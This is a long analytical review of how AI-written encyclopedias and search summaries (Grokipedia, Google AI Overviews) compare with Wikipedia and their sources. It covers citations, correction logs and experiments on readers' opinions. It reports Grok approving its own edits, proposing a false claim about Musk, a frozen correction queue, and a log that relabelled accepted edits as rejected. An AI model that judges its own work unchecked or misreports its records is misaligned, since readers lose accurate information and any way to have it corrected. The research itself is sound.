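Alessa and colleagues assume that a summary should keep the framing of its source. Liscio and colleagues make a better case for this. In one of their examples, a journalist quotes charities that strongly condemn an American climate plan. "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be an accurate summary, but it would leave out their anger, which the journalist had chosen to show. By this standard, the browser summaries that Xia and colleagues studied were often faulty, because they usually toned down angry articles.

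Keeping the source's framing is a sensible standard for a summary of a particular article, which should show readers what that article is like, but it makes less sense for an encyclopedia or a general answer. If a company calls its new battery "revolutionary" in a press release, an encyclopedia should drop the word, even though this would count as a shift from positive to neutral in a framing-change score. Wikipedia's policy requires editors to make this kind of change.

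Vlahos and colleagues' evidence suggests that Grokipedia replaced one slant with another, at least for politicians. They cite earlier research that found Wikipedia's articles somewhat more negative about public figures on the right than about those on the left. Some of Grokipedia's extra praise for Republicans could be a correction, which is what Musk says he wants. But a correction should make the articles more neutral overall, and all four of the study's judges rated Grokipedia's articles as less neutral than Wikipedia's. Some individual articles may well have improved.

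Measuring only how far a text's framing moves from its source doesn't show whether the text is fair. Suppose a source scores −0.4 on a scale from −1 (hostile) to +1 (flattering), and a fair account would score 0. A text that scores +0.1 is 0.5 from its source but only 0.1 from fair. A copy of the source would be rated better on framing change because it hasn't moved, even though it is 0.4 from fair.

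A fair account won't always score 0, either. An accurate biography of a serial killer will be overwhelmingly negative, and adding praise for balance would mislead readers. Someone therefore has to read reliable sources and judge how much praise or blame they support before deciding whether a shift is an improvement. For Hadad and colleagues' outliers, this would mean checking each added compliment and each missing controversy against those sources, which is feasible for a few dozen leads.

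## Can readers trace and challenge what the system wrote?

A researcher can check a few dozen lead sections against reliable sources, but most readers have only the page in front of them. Readers who doubt a sentence need to know where it came from, and they need a way to get it changed if it is wrong or one-sided. Tracing a sentence depends on its provenance, the record of its origin and later changes.

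Measures that score only an article's text can't detect whether readers can trace or challenge its claims. In November 2025, Tuquero ran Grokipedia's "Monday" article through a plagiarism checker and found a 96 percent match with Wikipedia's. The two articles would get almost the same scores for accuracy, coverage and framing. But Wikipedia's listed 22 references, while Grokipedia's had only a notice that the content came from Wikipedia. A reader who doubted a claim about the word's origin would have had to click through to Wikipedia to check it.

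Citations are less useful for finding what a text leaves out. If an encyclopedia never mentions a senator's main accuser, no footnote will show that she is missing. When a Wikipedia editor deletes her from an article, the edit history keeps the passage and another editor can restore it. An article that a model wrote from scratch has no earlier version, so readers can't look up what the model left out or restore it.

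### Does Grokipedia cite more sources than Wikipedia, or fewer?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia cites more. Yasseri and Mohammadi counted 20.8 references per thousand words on Grokipedia and 35.0 on Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources as Wikipedia.

Length explains only part of this. An article that is three times as long can have fewer references per word and still have more in total, but Grokipedia's versions of Wikipedia's most-edited pages have fewer references by either measure. The table shows averages per article from Yasseri and Mohammadi's sample and from a smaller one that Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert collected almost a year later for *Epistemic Substitution* (2026).

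| Sample | Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,790 most-edited pages, November 2025 | Words | 6,281 | 7,662 |
| | References per 1,000 words | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| | References in total (rough estimate) | 220 | 159 |
| 1,000 most-edited pages, September 2026 | Words | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| | References per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| | References in total | 337 | 258 |

The other reason is that these pages are unusual. Volunteers have spent years adding references to them, and they were already long, so Grok had little room to expand them. Triedman and Mantzarlis looked at nearly every Grokipedia article. Their figures imply about 50 citations per article, and therefore about 25 on the matching Wikipedia page, which is less than a tenth of the number on the pages that Mehdizadeh and colleagues studied.

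Grokipedia's references also increase steadily with article length, by about 21 for every extra thousand words in Mehdizadeh and colleagues' sample. Suppose the same rate holds for short articles. If Wikipedia's article on a village has 600 words and 12 references, and Grok writes a 2,800-word version, the new article will have about 59 references. The density hardly changes, but the total increases almost fivefold. Most encyclopedia articles are more like the one on the village than the one on Elon Musk, so both studies can be right.

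Mehdizadeh and colleagues write that the steady rate is consistent with a mechanical quota, although they can't tell whether xAI set one. If Grok does add references at a fixed rate, the number of references is a poor measure of how well it researched a subject. Some references are also wrong or poorly sourced. Tuquero found that Grokipedia's article on the "culminating point", an idea from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, cited the wrong chapter of his book. Several references in the article on Adele's song "Hello" were Instagram videos that passed on other people's information without attribution.

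### How good are the sources?

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 websites whose reliability they have often discussed. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that sites the editors consider "generally unreliable" received 5.4 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9 percent of Wikipedia's. "Generally reliable" sites received 7.7 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 12.7 percent of Wikipedia's.

We would expect Wikipedia to do better on a test that its own editors wrote. The two categories also cover only 16 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 13 percent of Grokipedia's. But Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with a separate set of scores that combines several expert ratings of news sites. Sites that scored at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's.

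Grokipedia rarely cited the worst sources. It cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, out of more than 40 million citations, while Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia cited at least one site on Wikipedia's blacklist in 5.5 percent of its articles, and Wikipedia did so in 0.6 percent. Part of that ninefold gap comes from the number of citations, since an article with twice as many has more chances to include a bad one.

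### Whose authority do the articles rely on?

A reliable, politically neutral source can still be the wrong kind of source for a claim. For example, a company's press release is good evidence of when a product launched but poor evidence that the product is safe.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues took 1,000 subjects from Wikipedia's list of its most-revised articles, matched them with Grokipedia's versions in September 2026, and used Google's Gemini Flash 3.6 to assign each of the 594,172 citations to one of eight categories of source. The model classified the cited work, not the website that hosts it, so a scholarly book on Google Books counted as academic and an opinion column in *The New York Times* counted as opinion.

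| Kind of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic | 26.7% | 9.9% |
| Government | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Companies | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Charities, campaign groups and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Posts by private individuals | 1.4% | 6.6% |

The Grokipedia articles contain 25,574 academic citations, fewer than a third of the 89,763 in the Wikipedia articles, so the academic share didn't fall simply because Grok kept the academic sources and added others. The share was lower in Grokipedia in all four broad subject areas. The gap was widest in history and society, where academic sources made up 36 percent of an average Wikipedia article's citations and 14 percent of a Grokipedia article's. In science and technology, the shares were 35 and 25 percent. Articles on the Holocaust and the American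 Revolutionary War were among those whose mix of sources differed most, while those on Switzerland and tropical cyclones had almost the same mix.

Some of the labels are unreliable. Claude Opus 5 labelled 400 of the citations again and agreed with Gemini on 82 percent. Two people then coded 150 citations on which the models had agreed and 50 on which they hadn't. Where the models had agreed, the two people gave the same label to 135 citations, and Gemini's label matched theirs on 134 of those. Where the models had disagreed, the two people gave the same label to only 15, and Gemini's matched theirs on 3 of those. Labelling errors could therefore easily explain the small difference in opinion pieces, but the difference in academic sources is much too large for that.

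Triedman and Mantzarlis had reported the opposite, that Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. Among the 100 websites each encyclopedia cited most, they counted 19 academic ones for Grokipedia and two for Wikipedia. But they classified websites, so a scholarly book that an editor cited through Google Books or the Internet Archive did not count as academic. About 10 percent of the Wikipedia citations in the later study link to books on those two sites. The earlier figures also cover all of Grokipedia at its launch, including many minor articles, and Grok may well cite more research than Wikipedia on obscure subjects and less on famous ones.

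Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that their categories are not a ranking of quality. A reader who wants to check a claim can do so more easily on a free web page than in a biography held by a university library. Academic work matters more to readers who won't check, because reviewers and editors have usually examined it already.

Grokipedia articles now cite other Grokipedia articles, which is bad for readers because the links only lead to more text by Grok. The September articles contained 269 of these citations across 29 pages, including those on Iran and Israel. The researchers also had November 2025 copies of 69 of the articles and found no such citations in them.

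### Who decides on a correction?

Wikipedia's readers can usually change an article themselves, while Grokipedia's can only suggest changes. A registered reader highlights a passage and submits a suggestion through a form. Grok marks it as approved or rejected, and the status of an approved suggestion should then change to "implemented".

At launch, articles adapted from Wikipedia had a public log of Grok's changes, but other articles did not. By January 2026, the site had a live feed of edits, and each article now has a log of suggestions.

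Hadad and colleagues studied 13,116 proposed edits from the first four weeks, about three per user. For 845 pages with edits on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, they also calculated a complexity score from the editing data and compared the two sites. The correlation was only 0.18, so the pages with complex editing on Wikipedia were mostly different from those on Grokipedia. However, the scores are probably noisy because there were so few proposals, and this would also lower the correlation.

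Grok soon made most of the suggestions it was judging. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University analysed edits from October 2025 to January 2026. CJR reports that Grok's own suggestions jumped in December and eventually made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. A decision typically took about three minutes.

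Someone whose biography contains a false claim would probably welcome a decision in three minutes. Grok also gives reasons for its decisions. For example, it proposed a line about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, refusing an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the line, as many human editors would have, because it would emphasise "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance".

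Still, rejecting a third of its own suggestions doesn't show that Grok catches its own mistakes. If the model gets a fact wrong when it suggests an edit, it may approve the edit for the same reason. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. A batch released by the US government the day before had mentioned Musk several times. CJR doesn't report whether Grok accepted the suggestion. On Wikipedia, the person who reviews an edit may have read different sources from the person who made it.

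### The five months without edits

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a dull, well-documented fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public on 12 June. Other users had already suggested it, some the day after the sale, and all the requests were still "in review".

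To find out how widespread this was, they typed the 10,000 most common words in Grokipedia's titles into its search box, which suggests the most-viewed matching pages. This produced over 300,000 pages, and 34,519 of them had at least one suggested edit. Among 225,496 suggestions, they found no decisions from the previous three months. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 edits on 24 April, the day users submitted them, and had made no decisions since. The pattern was the same for politicians of both parties and for a second-division football club, so the page's subject did not explain it.

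The queue might have stopped while Grok kept changing articles in the background. To check, DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no text changes. If Grok had changed even 1 percent of all pages, the chance of finding no changes in a random sample of 480 would be below 1 percent. The archived pages weren't a random sample, but archives tend to favour well-known pages, which also need updates most.

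Spam doesn't explain the halt, since 97 percent of the suggestions were factual updates, and Grok had approved or implemented 76.5 percent of them before April. Grok's own suggestions, 57.8 percent of the total, had stopped in stages between March and mid-April. People kept submitting about 216 suggestions a week, apparently unaware that nothing was processing them.

By August, 13,002 suggestions in the sample were unresolved. At 216 new suggestions a week, only about 3,000 of these can have arrived after April, so most of the backlog was probably there before the freeze. Thirteen volunteers had made 42.6 percent of all the human suggestions, and the most active had submitted over 8,000.

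DiResta and Robertson also found that the log's record of past decisions had changed. Each suggested edit was attached to a particular passage. When the apparent mass rewrite of 14 March 2026 removed these passages, the software relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's archive lists ten approved edits from the week of the launch to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The live site now shows nine of them as rejected, although their content seems to be in the article.

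This is arguably worse than the freeze, because users can see that a suggestion is stuck but have no reason to suspect that the log now lists their successful correction as a failure. Researchers who calculated Grok's acceptance rate from the live log would get too low a figure, and the 76.5 percent may also be too low. The error was discovered only because the Tow Center had kept its own copy.

### Has editing resumed?

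Editing had resumed by 30 September, when CHIP Online reported that Grok was also rechecking some entries. Version 0.3 followed with a new logo and redesigned home and live-edits pages, according to the Chinese technology news report *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (IT之家, 2026).

The articles changed too. *Slopopedia lurches back*, a blog post by Camestros Felapton (2026), notes that Grokipedia now lists the actor Sam Neill and others who died after April as dead, and describes Andy Burnham as Britain's prime minister instead of the mayor of Greater Manchester. Felapton still found many errors on less prominent pages. None of the three reports mentions whether xAI cleared the backlog or corrected the false rejections.

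For five months, then, someone with a mistake in their Grokipedia biography had no way to get it fixed, and the mistake could spread. Similarweb, a web analytics firm, estimates that the site had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews all cite it. To remove a false claim from a chatbot's answer, a reader would have to notice that it came from Grokipedia, get Grok to change the article, and then wait for the chatbot to retrieve the new version. The second step was impossible during the freeze. If the chatbot used the article without citing it, the reader would not know that the claim came from Grokipedia.

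Answers that a chatbot or search engine writes on request are even harder to challenge. Users can report a bad answer to the company, but no public page shows the report or the company's response, and the next person may get the same mistake in different words.

### How much does openness help?

Wikipedia's open records don't make it balanced. Mehdizadeh and colleagues list known problems, including a shortage of women among its editors, uneven coverage of the world, and editors who hide that they are paid. The rule that every claim needs a published source also favours people and places that publishers already write about. Anyone could have added Hungarian sources to the Romanian article on the Battle of Posada, but it stayed one-sided.

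Few readers open an article's edit history, and those who do may face thousands of revisions. Readers who never open it can still benefit, because one person who finds a bad edit can fix it for everyone. But this works only if somebody is watching the page, and an article on a minor official in a small country may go years without a second editor.

An AI system could in principle keep a much better record of how it wrote an article than Wikipedia does. Wikipedia's edit history shows which words changed, but not which books the editor read, which ones they ignored or why. An AI system could store every search query, every page it retrieved and the passage behind each sentence, along with the model version and its instructions. A reader who wondered why an article on a dam barely mentioned the displaced villagers could then check whether the search had missed them or the model had left them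 out. Grok's written reasons are a small step in this direction, although the reasons a model gives for a decision may not be what caused it.

DiResta and Robertson also think an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover more events and people than volunteers do, particularly with humans involved. Grokipedia's problems with its log don't seem inherent in the technology. When the March rewrite broke the links to old passages, the software could have kept each "approved" entry and added a second line with the date of the rewrite. Wikipedia's edit histories already work much like this, since a later edit adds an entry and leaves the old one in place.

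## Do these differences change what readers believe or do?

Provenance and corrections matter most if AI-written text influences its readers. Studies that compare Grokipedia, AI search tools and summaries with their sources show only that wording or content differs. For example, Goyal and colleagues say they did not measure whether the loss of first-person accounts in Reddit Answers affects readers' trust, understanding, sense of what most people think, or decisions.

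A change in the text influences readers only if they read the changed passage, accept it without finding the missing or contrary information elsewhere, and believe something different as a result.

This last condition requires a comparison. If 60 of 100 people who read an AI summary approve of a dam, the summary may have had no influence, because 60 of 100 people who read the sources might approve too. If only 40 of 100 source readers approve, the summary probably raised approval by about 20 people in 100. The measured effect also depends on what people would have read instead, which might be a Wikipedia article, a forum thread or a few headlines.

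### How often do people open the sources?

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's July 2025 analysis, *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which used software to record the browsing of 900 American adults that March. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

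Summaries may not have caused all of this difference. Google shows them mostly for questions and longer searches, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not need to click anything. The researchers repeated the searches in April to find out which produced a summary, so they didn't see exactly what the participants had seen. Google objected to the study's "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*.

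The Pew researchers later addressed part of this problem in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which used the same data but accounted for the type of search and each person's habits. The odds of clicking a result were still about half as high when there was an Overview, although the gap was smaller for longer searches. The researchers caution that their data can't show cause and effect.

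In an experiment from early 2026, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. For two weeks, a browser extension removed the AI Overviews from the search pages of 374 of them, chosen at random, and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 used Google as normal. About 42 percent of searches triggered an Overview, or would have without the extension.

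| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that trigger an Overview** | | |
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, Overview at the top | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| **Searches that don't trigger one** | | |
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

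Overviews reduced clicks by 38 percent, but only when the Overview was at the top of the page. The small difference in the last row could easily be chance, as we would expect, since the extension changed nothing on those pages. People who saw Overviews did not find search easier or rate the results as better than people who didn't, so the study found no evidence of one of the main benefits Overviews are supposed to have.

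The extension sent the remaining 295 people to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many of them uninstalled or bypassed the extension, so the even lower click rate among those who stayed is only weak evidence of AI Mode's effect.

In a later account with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the Overviews received about 8 percent of all clicks. If this refers to clicks on pages with an Overview, people clicked these links about three times per 100 searches, which is more than Pew found but still rare.

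So most people who see an Overview don't check it against its sources, at least not right away. But when the researchers hid the Overviews, 54 percent of searches of the same kind still ended without a click to another website. Many people were presumably already relying on the headlines and short extracts on the results page. The Overview prevented a click in about 18 of every 100 searches.

Clicking a link also doesn't necessarily mean that someone is checking the Overview. They may open a page to buy shoes, or read one article with the same slant as the Overview. A more informative measure would be how often people open a page that contradicts the Overview or contains something important that it left out.

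### Can an accurate text change opinions?

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested accurate AI summaries against Wikipedia. The 1,912 American participants read about two events that few people know well: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

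The researchers randomly gave each participant either text from Wikipedia or one of three versions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version came from an ordinary request for a summary. For the other two, they gave the model a set of liberal or conservative opinions to adopt. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

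| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, ordinary request | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. A *d* of 0.14 is small. A randomly chosen reader of the ordinary AI summary would have a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

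This finding is good evidence that a text can pass an accuracy audit and still influence its readers. It is much weaker evidence that bias audits are insufficient, because the versions differed in political slant, which those audits are designed to detect.

The result for the ordinary summary is also rather fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found that the summary had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each. Small effects often disappear when researchers split a sample, but an overall shift must come from at least one of the groups. The liberal version shifted all three groups, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

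Participants also learned more from the AI summaries than from Wikipedia. Those who read the ordinary AI version scored higher on factual questions about the two events, with a *d* of 0.48, more than three times the size of that version's effect on opinion. Those who read the slanted versions also scored higher than Wikipedia readers. The AI texts tended to have shorter sentences and be easier to read, which may be the reason. However, ChatGPT wrote the questions, so they may have favoured the points it tends to emphasise, and participants answered them immediately after reading.

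The same text can teach people more facts and also shift their opinions. A test of how well readers understand an AI encyclopedia would have detected the gain in knowledge but not the shift in opinion.

### What if the summary gives only one side?

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025; a different Xu from the one who measured AI Overviews) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, written by GPT-4o, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summary used only information already on the page.

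The table shows how far opinions on a six-point scale moved towards the summary's side, compared with those of people who saw no summary.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.15 (may be chance) | 0.35 |
| Views on policy | 0.06 (may be chance) | 0.34 |

The shifts in attitude have a *d* of about 0.25, nearly twice the effect of the ordinary summary in the history experiment. Xu, Dash and colleagues conclude that summaries influence all three outcomes, but the summaries of benefits clearly changed only attitudes. Summaries of harms may be more persuasive, although the differences between the two columns could also be due to chance.

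The one-sided summary influenced participants even though they could see both sides. They spent about as long on the page as people who saw no summary, so extra reading time doesn't explain the result. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes somewhat more than one in the middle, but position made no clear difference to intentions or policy views.

The experiment had no balanced summary, so it can't show what a typical AI Overview does to opinions. A balanced summary might have had no effect or made people's views more moderate. Participants also couldn't click on the results. Some of the material contained false claims, which the researchers corrected afterwards, so the experiment was not purely a test of accurate text.

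A change in belief can be good for readers. Raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria, so a summary that makes people more wary of it may well do them good.

### Do summaries change what people think others believe?

When a system merges a discussion into one text, readers can lose track of how many people hold each view. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 144 people who read simulated online discussions of political topics. Some summaries described the arguments in words, while others gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

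The written summaries made polarised discussions seem more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. This resembles false balance, because a summary with one sentence for each camp looks the same whether the commenters split 50–50 or 90–10. Percentages show the split, but they made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did.

A summary that keeps people from changing their minds may help or harm them, depending on whether the majority was simply loud or had good arguments. The sample is also small, and small experiments that find an effect often overestimate its size.

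*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in simulated social media discussions. AI summaries improved the quality of participants' comments without systematically making them more toxic or negative. However, people participated less, and their comments became more similar to the summary. If many people read the same summary before they comment, the discussion could become more polite and informed but contain fewer different ideas.

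Conversational AI search can also increase selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that agrees with one's existing views, according to a 2024 experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao that Goyal and colleagues cite. The effect was strongest when the system reinforced the user's opinion. The experiment tested AI systems that are now more than two years old, but it identifies a risk that experiments with fixed texts can't detect, because the researchers choose what participants read. Chatbot users can choose their own questions and keep asking until they get answers they like.

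### Which change in the text matters?

These experiments mostly test selection, consolidation and evaluative framing together. Shu and colleagues attribute the shifts in opinion in the history experiment to framing. All the texts answered the same factual questions, but GPT-4o and Wikipedia's editors could have chosen different facts for the rest, so selection may also have contributed. The one-sided health summaries omitted the other side, hid the disagreement between the results and put the remaining claims in a prominent box, and any of these changes could have caused the effect.

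The discussion experiment comes closest to testing consolidation, because its two kinds of summary presented the same disagreement differently. The disease experiment that Entman describes isolates wording much better, because the two descriptions of each programme were equivalent. The effect was very large, but participants chose between two programmes in an imaginary crisis, which is quite different from reading an encyclopedia.

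Testing the three changes separately would not be hard. A researcher could write four versions of an article about a dam:

- The original gives all the facts about power output and displaced people, including two conflicting estimates of how many lost their homes.
- The selection version leaves out most of the facts about displaced people.
- The consolidation version replaces the two estimates with "many people" and is otherwise identical.
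- The framing version keeps every fact but changes "the company evicted the villagers" to "the company cleared the valley".

Comparing each altered version with the original would show how much each change matters. The researcher would need about 800 readers per version, or 3,200 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.14. This is affordable, given that Xu, Dash and colleagues recruited 2,004 people and paid each a dollar.

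### Do these effects carry over to daily life?

Participants in these experiments read a text because they were asked to. Outside an experiment, people skim, get distracted and read other things on the same subject, which should make a single summary less influential. But they may read less critically when they only want a quick answer.

Readers' familiarity with a subject probably matters a lot. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Karell, one of the researchers behind the history experiment, as saying that they would probably have found no effect for famous events such as the January 6 riot, because many people already hold strong views about them. In the health experiment, summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the subject, but summaries of harms changed attitudes about equally regardless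 of what people knew.

In their research on Grokipedia, Hadad and colleagues looked for changes in framing on heavily read pages about subjects such as Donald Trump and Project 2025. If Karell is right, though, an encyclopedia's introduction will change few readers' minds about Trump. Readers may be easier to influence on subjects that are contested but obscure, such as a candidate for a local office, a minor historical conflict or a new medical treatment. Auditors looking for the changes that influence readers most should probably include more pages on such subjects.

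Researchers also can't assume that readers notice the same slant that an LLM judge does. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* tested answers that varied in detail and confidence.

The 2025 experiment found a noticeable gap between the position an AI answer took and the position participants thought it took. A sentence that a judge labels as praise may therefore seem neutral to many readers, or the reverse. In 22.1 percent of cases, participants' beliefs didn't change.

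The biggest unknown is how these effects change over time. The history and health experiments measured opinions within minutes of reading, so the effects might have disappeared by the next day. Karell calls the effects modest but thinks they could accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, which the experiment did not test. They would be more likely to accumulate if a person's usual tool always leaned the same way, because slants that varied from one answer to the next might largely cancel out.

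Small effects could still matter because so many people use these tools. AI Overviews alone reach more than two billion people, according to Xu and colleagues' measurements of Google search. If everyone read the text and the effect lasted, a *d* of 0.14 would move about five or six people in every 100 from one side to the other on a proposal that evenly divides the public, which could decide a close vote. The experiments don't support either assumption.

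With participants' consent, researchers could use a browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's to replace some summaries with accurate versions that select or frame the facts differently, and then ask about participants' beliefs a month later. Participants might not notice the replacements, since more than 95 percent of the people who used Google with or without Overviews in Agarwal and Sen's study either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure.

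## How would a fuller audit work, and how far can its measurements be trusted?

Researchers have measured coverage, loss of disagreement, framing and references in separate studies, mostly on different texts. A fuller audit would apply all of these measures to the same answers or articles, along with the older tests of accuracy and political lean. The procedure below takes its steps from those studies, but it isn't an established standard, and none of the research groups carried out all of it.

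### The steps

1. Copy the reference corpus and note the date. For an AI encyclopedia, copy its articles on the same day, or events in between may look like changes by the AI.
2. Choose the questions or pages before reading any output. Include obscure and uncontroversial subjects, and pages that the system lacks.
3. Put each question to the system several times within a few hours, because the sources can change from run to run, and repeat the whole set some weeks later.
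4. Save every answer and refusal with the date, the location and the version of the system. Save the full text of the source pages too, before they change.
5. Score accuracy, political lean, coverage, conflict preservation, evaluative framing and provenance separately. Have people label a random sample for each measure, to find out how often the LLM judge is wrong.
6. Break the results down by subject, political side and type of page, and include the variation between runs in the margin of error.

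Most comparisons of two encyclopedias leave out the pages that only one of them has. Vlahos and colleagues started with 9,752 members of government, matched 6,846 of them to scores for their party's ideology, found articles on both sites for 1,836 and kept 1,394 after further checks. Batzdorfer and Tölkes (2026), in *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions*, started with the 1,000 most populous cities in each of two countries, the United States and Germany. They could compare 986 American cities but only 401 German ones, mainly because they found no Grokipedia article for the rest. The results describe how the matched articles differ, but a German reader might care more about the 599 cities that were excluded. An auditor should count these exclusions as a finding about selection.

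Ignoring the variation between runs can make a result look far more certain than it is. Goyal and colleagues analysed each run of Reddit Answers separately and combined the estimates with Rubin's rules, a statistical method. For *m* runs:

total variance = average variance within a run + (1 + 1/m) × variance between runs

Suppose forum coverage is 16, 20 and 24 points below average in three runs of the audit, each with a standard error of 2. The variance within a run is 2², or 4, and the variance between runs is 16. The total variance is 4 + 4/3 × 16, or about 25, so the combined estimate of 20 points has a standard error of about 5, compared with the 2 that would have been reported from a single run.

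### What each score measures

| Measure | Unit | Comparison point | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Statement in the text | Saved source pages | Ignores what the text leaves out |
| Political lean | Sentence or article, grouped by party | Matching article, or an answer to the opposite request | Opposite shifts cancel out; a description of conservative views can score as support for them |
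| Coverage | Fact or claim in the corpus, grouped by side | Dated copy of the corpus | Counts a trivial fact the same as an important one |
| Conflict preservation | Dispute between sources | Experts' list of open and settled disputes | Experts may disagree about which disputes are open |
| Evaluative framing | Sentence, or relation between two actors | Source text, plus an expert's view of what is fair | Can mistake a flattering fact for flattery |
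| Provenance | Statement, or request for a correction | Saved source pages and the public log of changes | A system can add references that don't support the text |

Which system looks worse can depend on whether an audit counts responses or claims. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with web search on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. At least one false claim appeared in 42.9 percent of responses from xAI's Grok 4.3 and 41.1 percent of those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. But the average share of claims that were false was higher for Claude, at 4.3 percent compared with 3.6 percent for Grok. Grok's responses contained more claims, about 19 on average to Claude's 17, so they had more chances to include a false one. The paper describes Grok as the weakest model in every task, which is true of the share of responses containing a false claim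 but not of the share of claims that were false.

### Compared with what?

A 300-word answer about a dam has to leave out nearly everything written about it. No selection is neutral, so neither an omission nor a difference from another text is a fault in itself. Suppose an answer devotes 20 percent of its words to the people the dam displaced. The table shows how that answer might compare with four other texts.

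| Comparison point | Share on displaced people | The answer's difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the system retrieved | 50% | −30 points |
| Summary by an expert | 35% | −15 points |
| Wikipedia's article | 25% | −5 points |
| Another chatbot's answer | 10% | +10 points |

The same answer looks neglectful beside the retrieved pages and generous beside the other chatbot.

Comparing a system's output with the corpus is the right way to find out what the system did to its material, but the corpus is a poor guide to what the system should have done, because ten websites may have copied one press release. Comparing the output with another system's is easiest, but it can't reveal a fault that the two share. If both chatbots ignored the villagers completely, the measured difference would be zero.

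Wikipedia has the advantage that its rules and history are public, but it has its own gaps and slants. Vlahos and colleagues' results show how much these can matter. Their judges rated each politician's article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), and the researchers estimated how the ratings varied with nine positions of the politician's party, such as its support for LGBT equality.

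With a politician's other positions held fixed, each standard deviation of extra support for LGBT equality went with a rating 0.172 more favourable on Wikipedia relative to Grokipedia. Wikipedia's ratings rose by 0.077 and Grokipedia's fell by 0.095, so nearly half of this change in the gap came from Wikipedia. An auditor who treated Wikipedia as neutral would wrongly attribute all of it to Grokipedia. For each standard deviation further to the economic right, the gap moved by 0.226 in the politician's favour on Grokipedia, almost entirely because Grokipedia's own ratings rose by 0.221.

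An expert's summary comes closest of the four to a standard for what a good answer should contain. It's also the slowest and most expensive to produce, and a second expert might write a rather different one. The most practical approach is probably to compare every text with the corpus, pick out the largest differences, and ask several experts whether those differences are justified.

### What can four disagreeing judges establish?

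Vlahos and colleagues' study, from July 2026, can also be used to test the LLM judges, because four of them read the same 1,394 pairs of articles. The table shows how many articles each judge rated as neutral.

| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 points |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 points |
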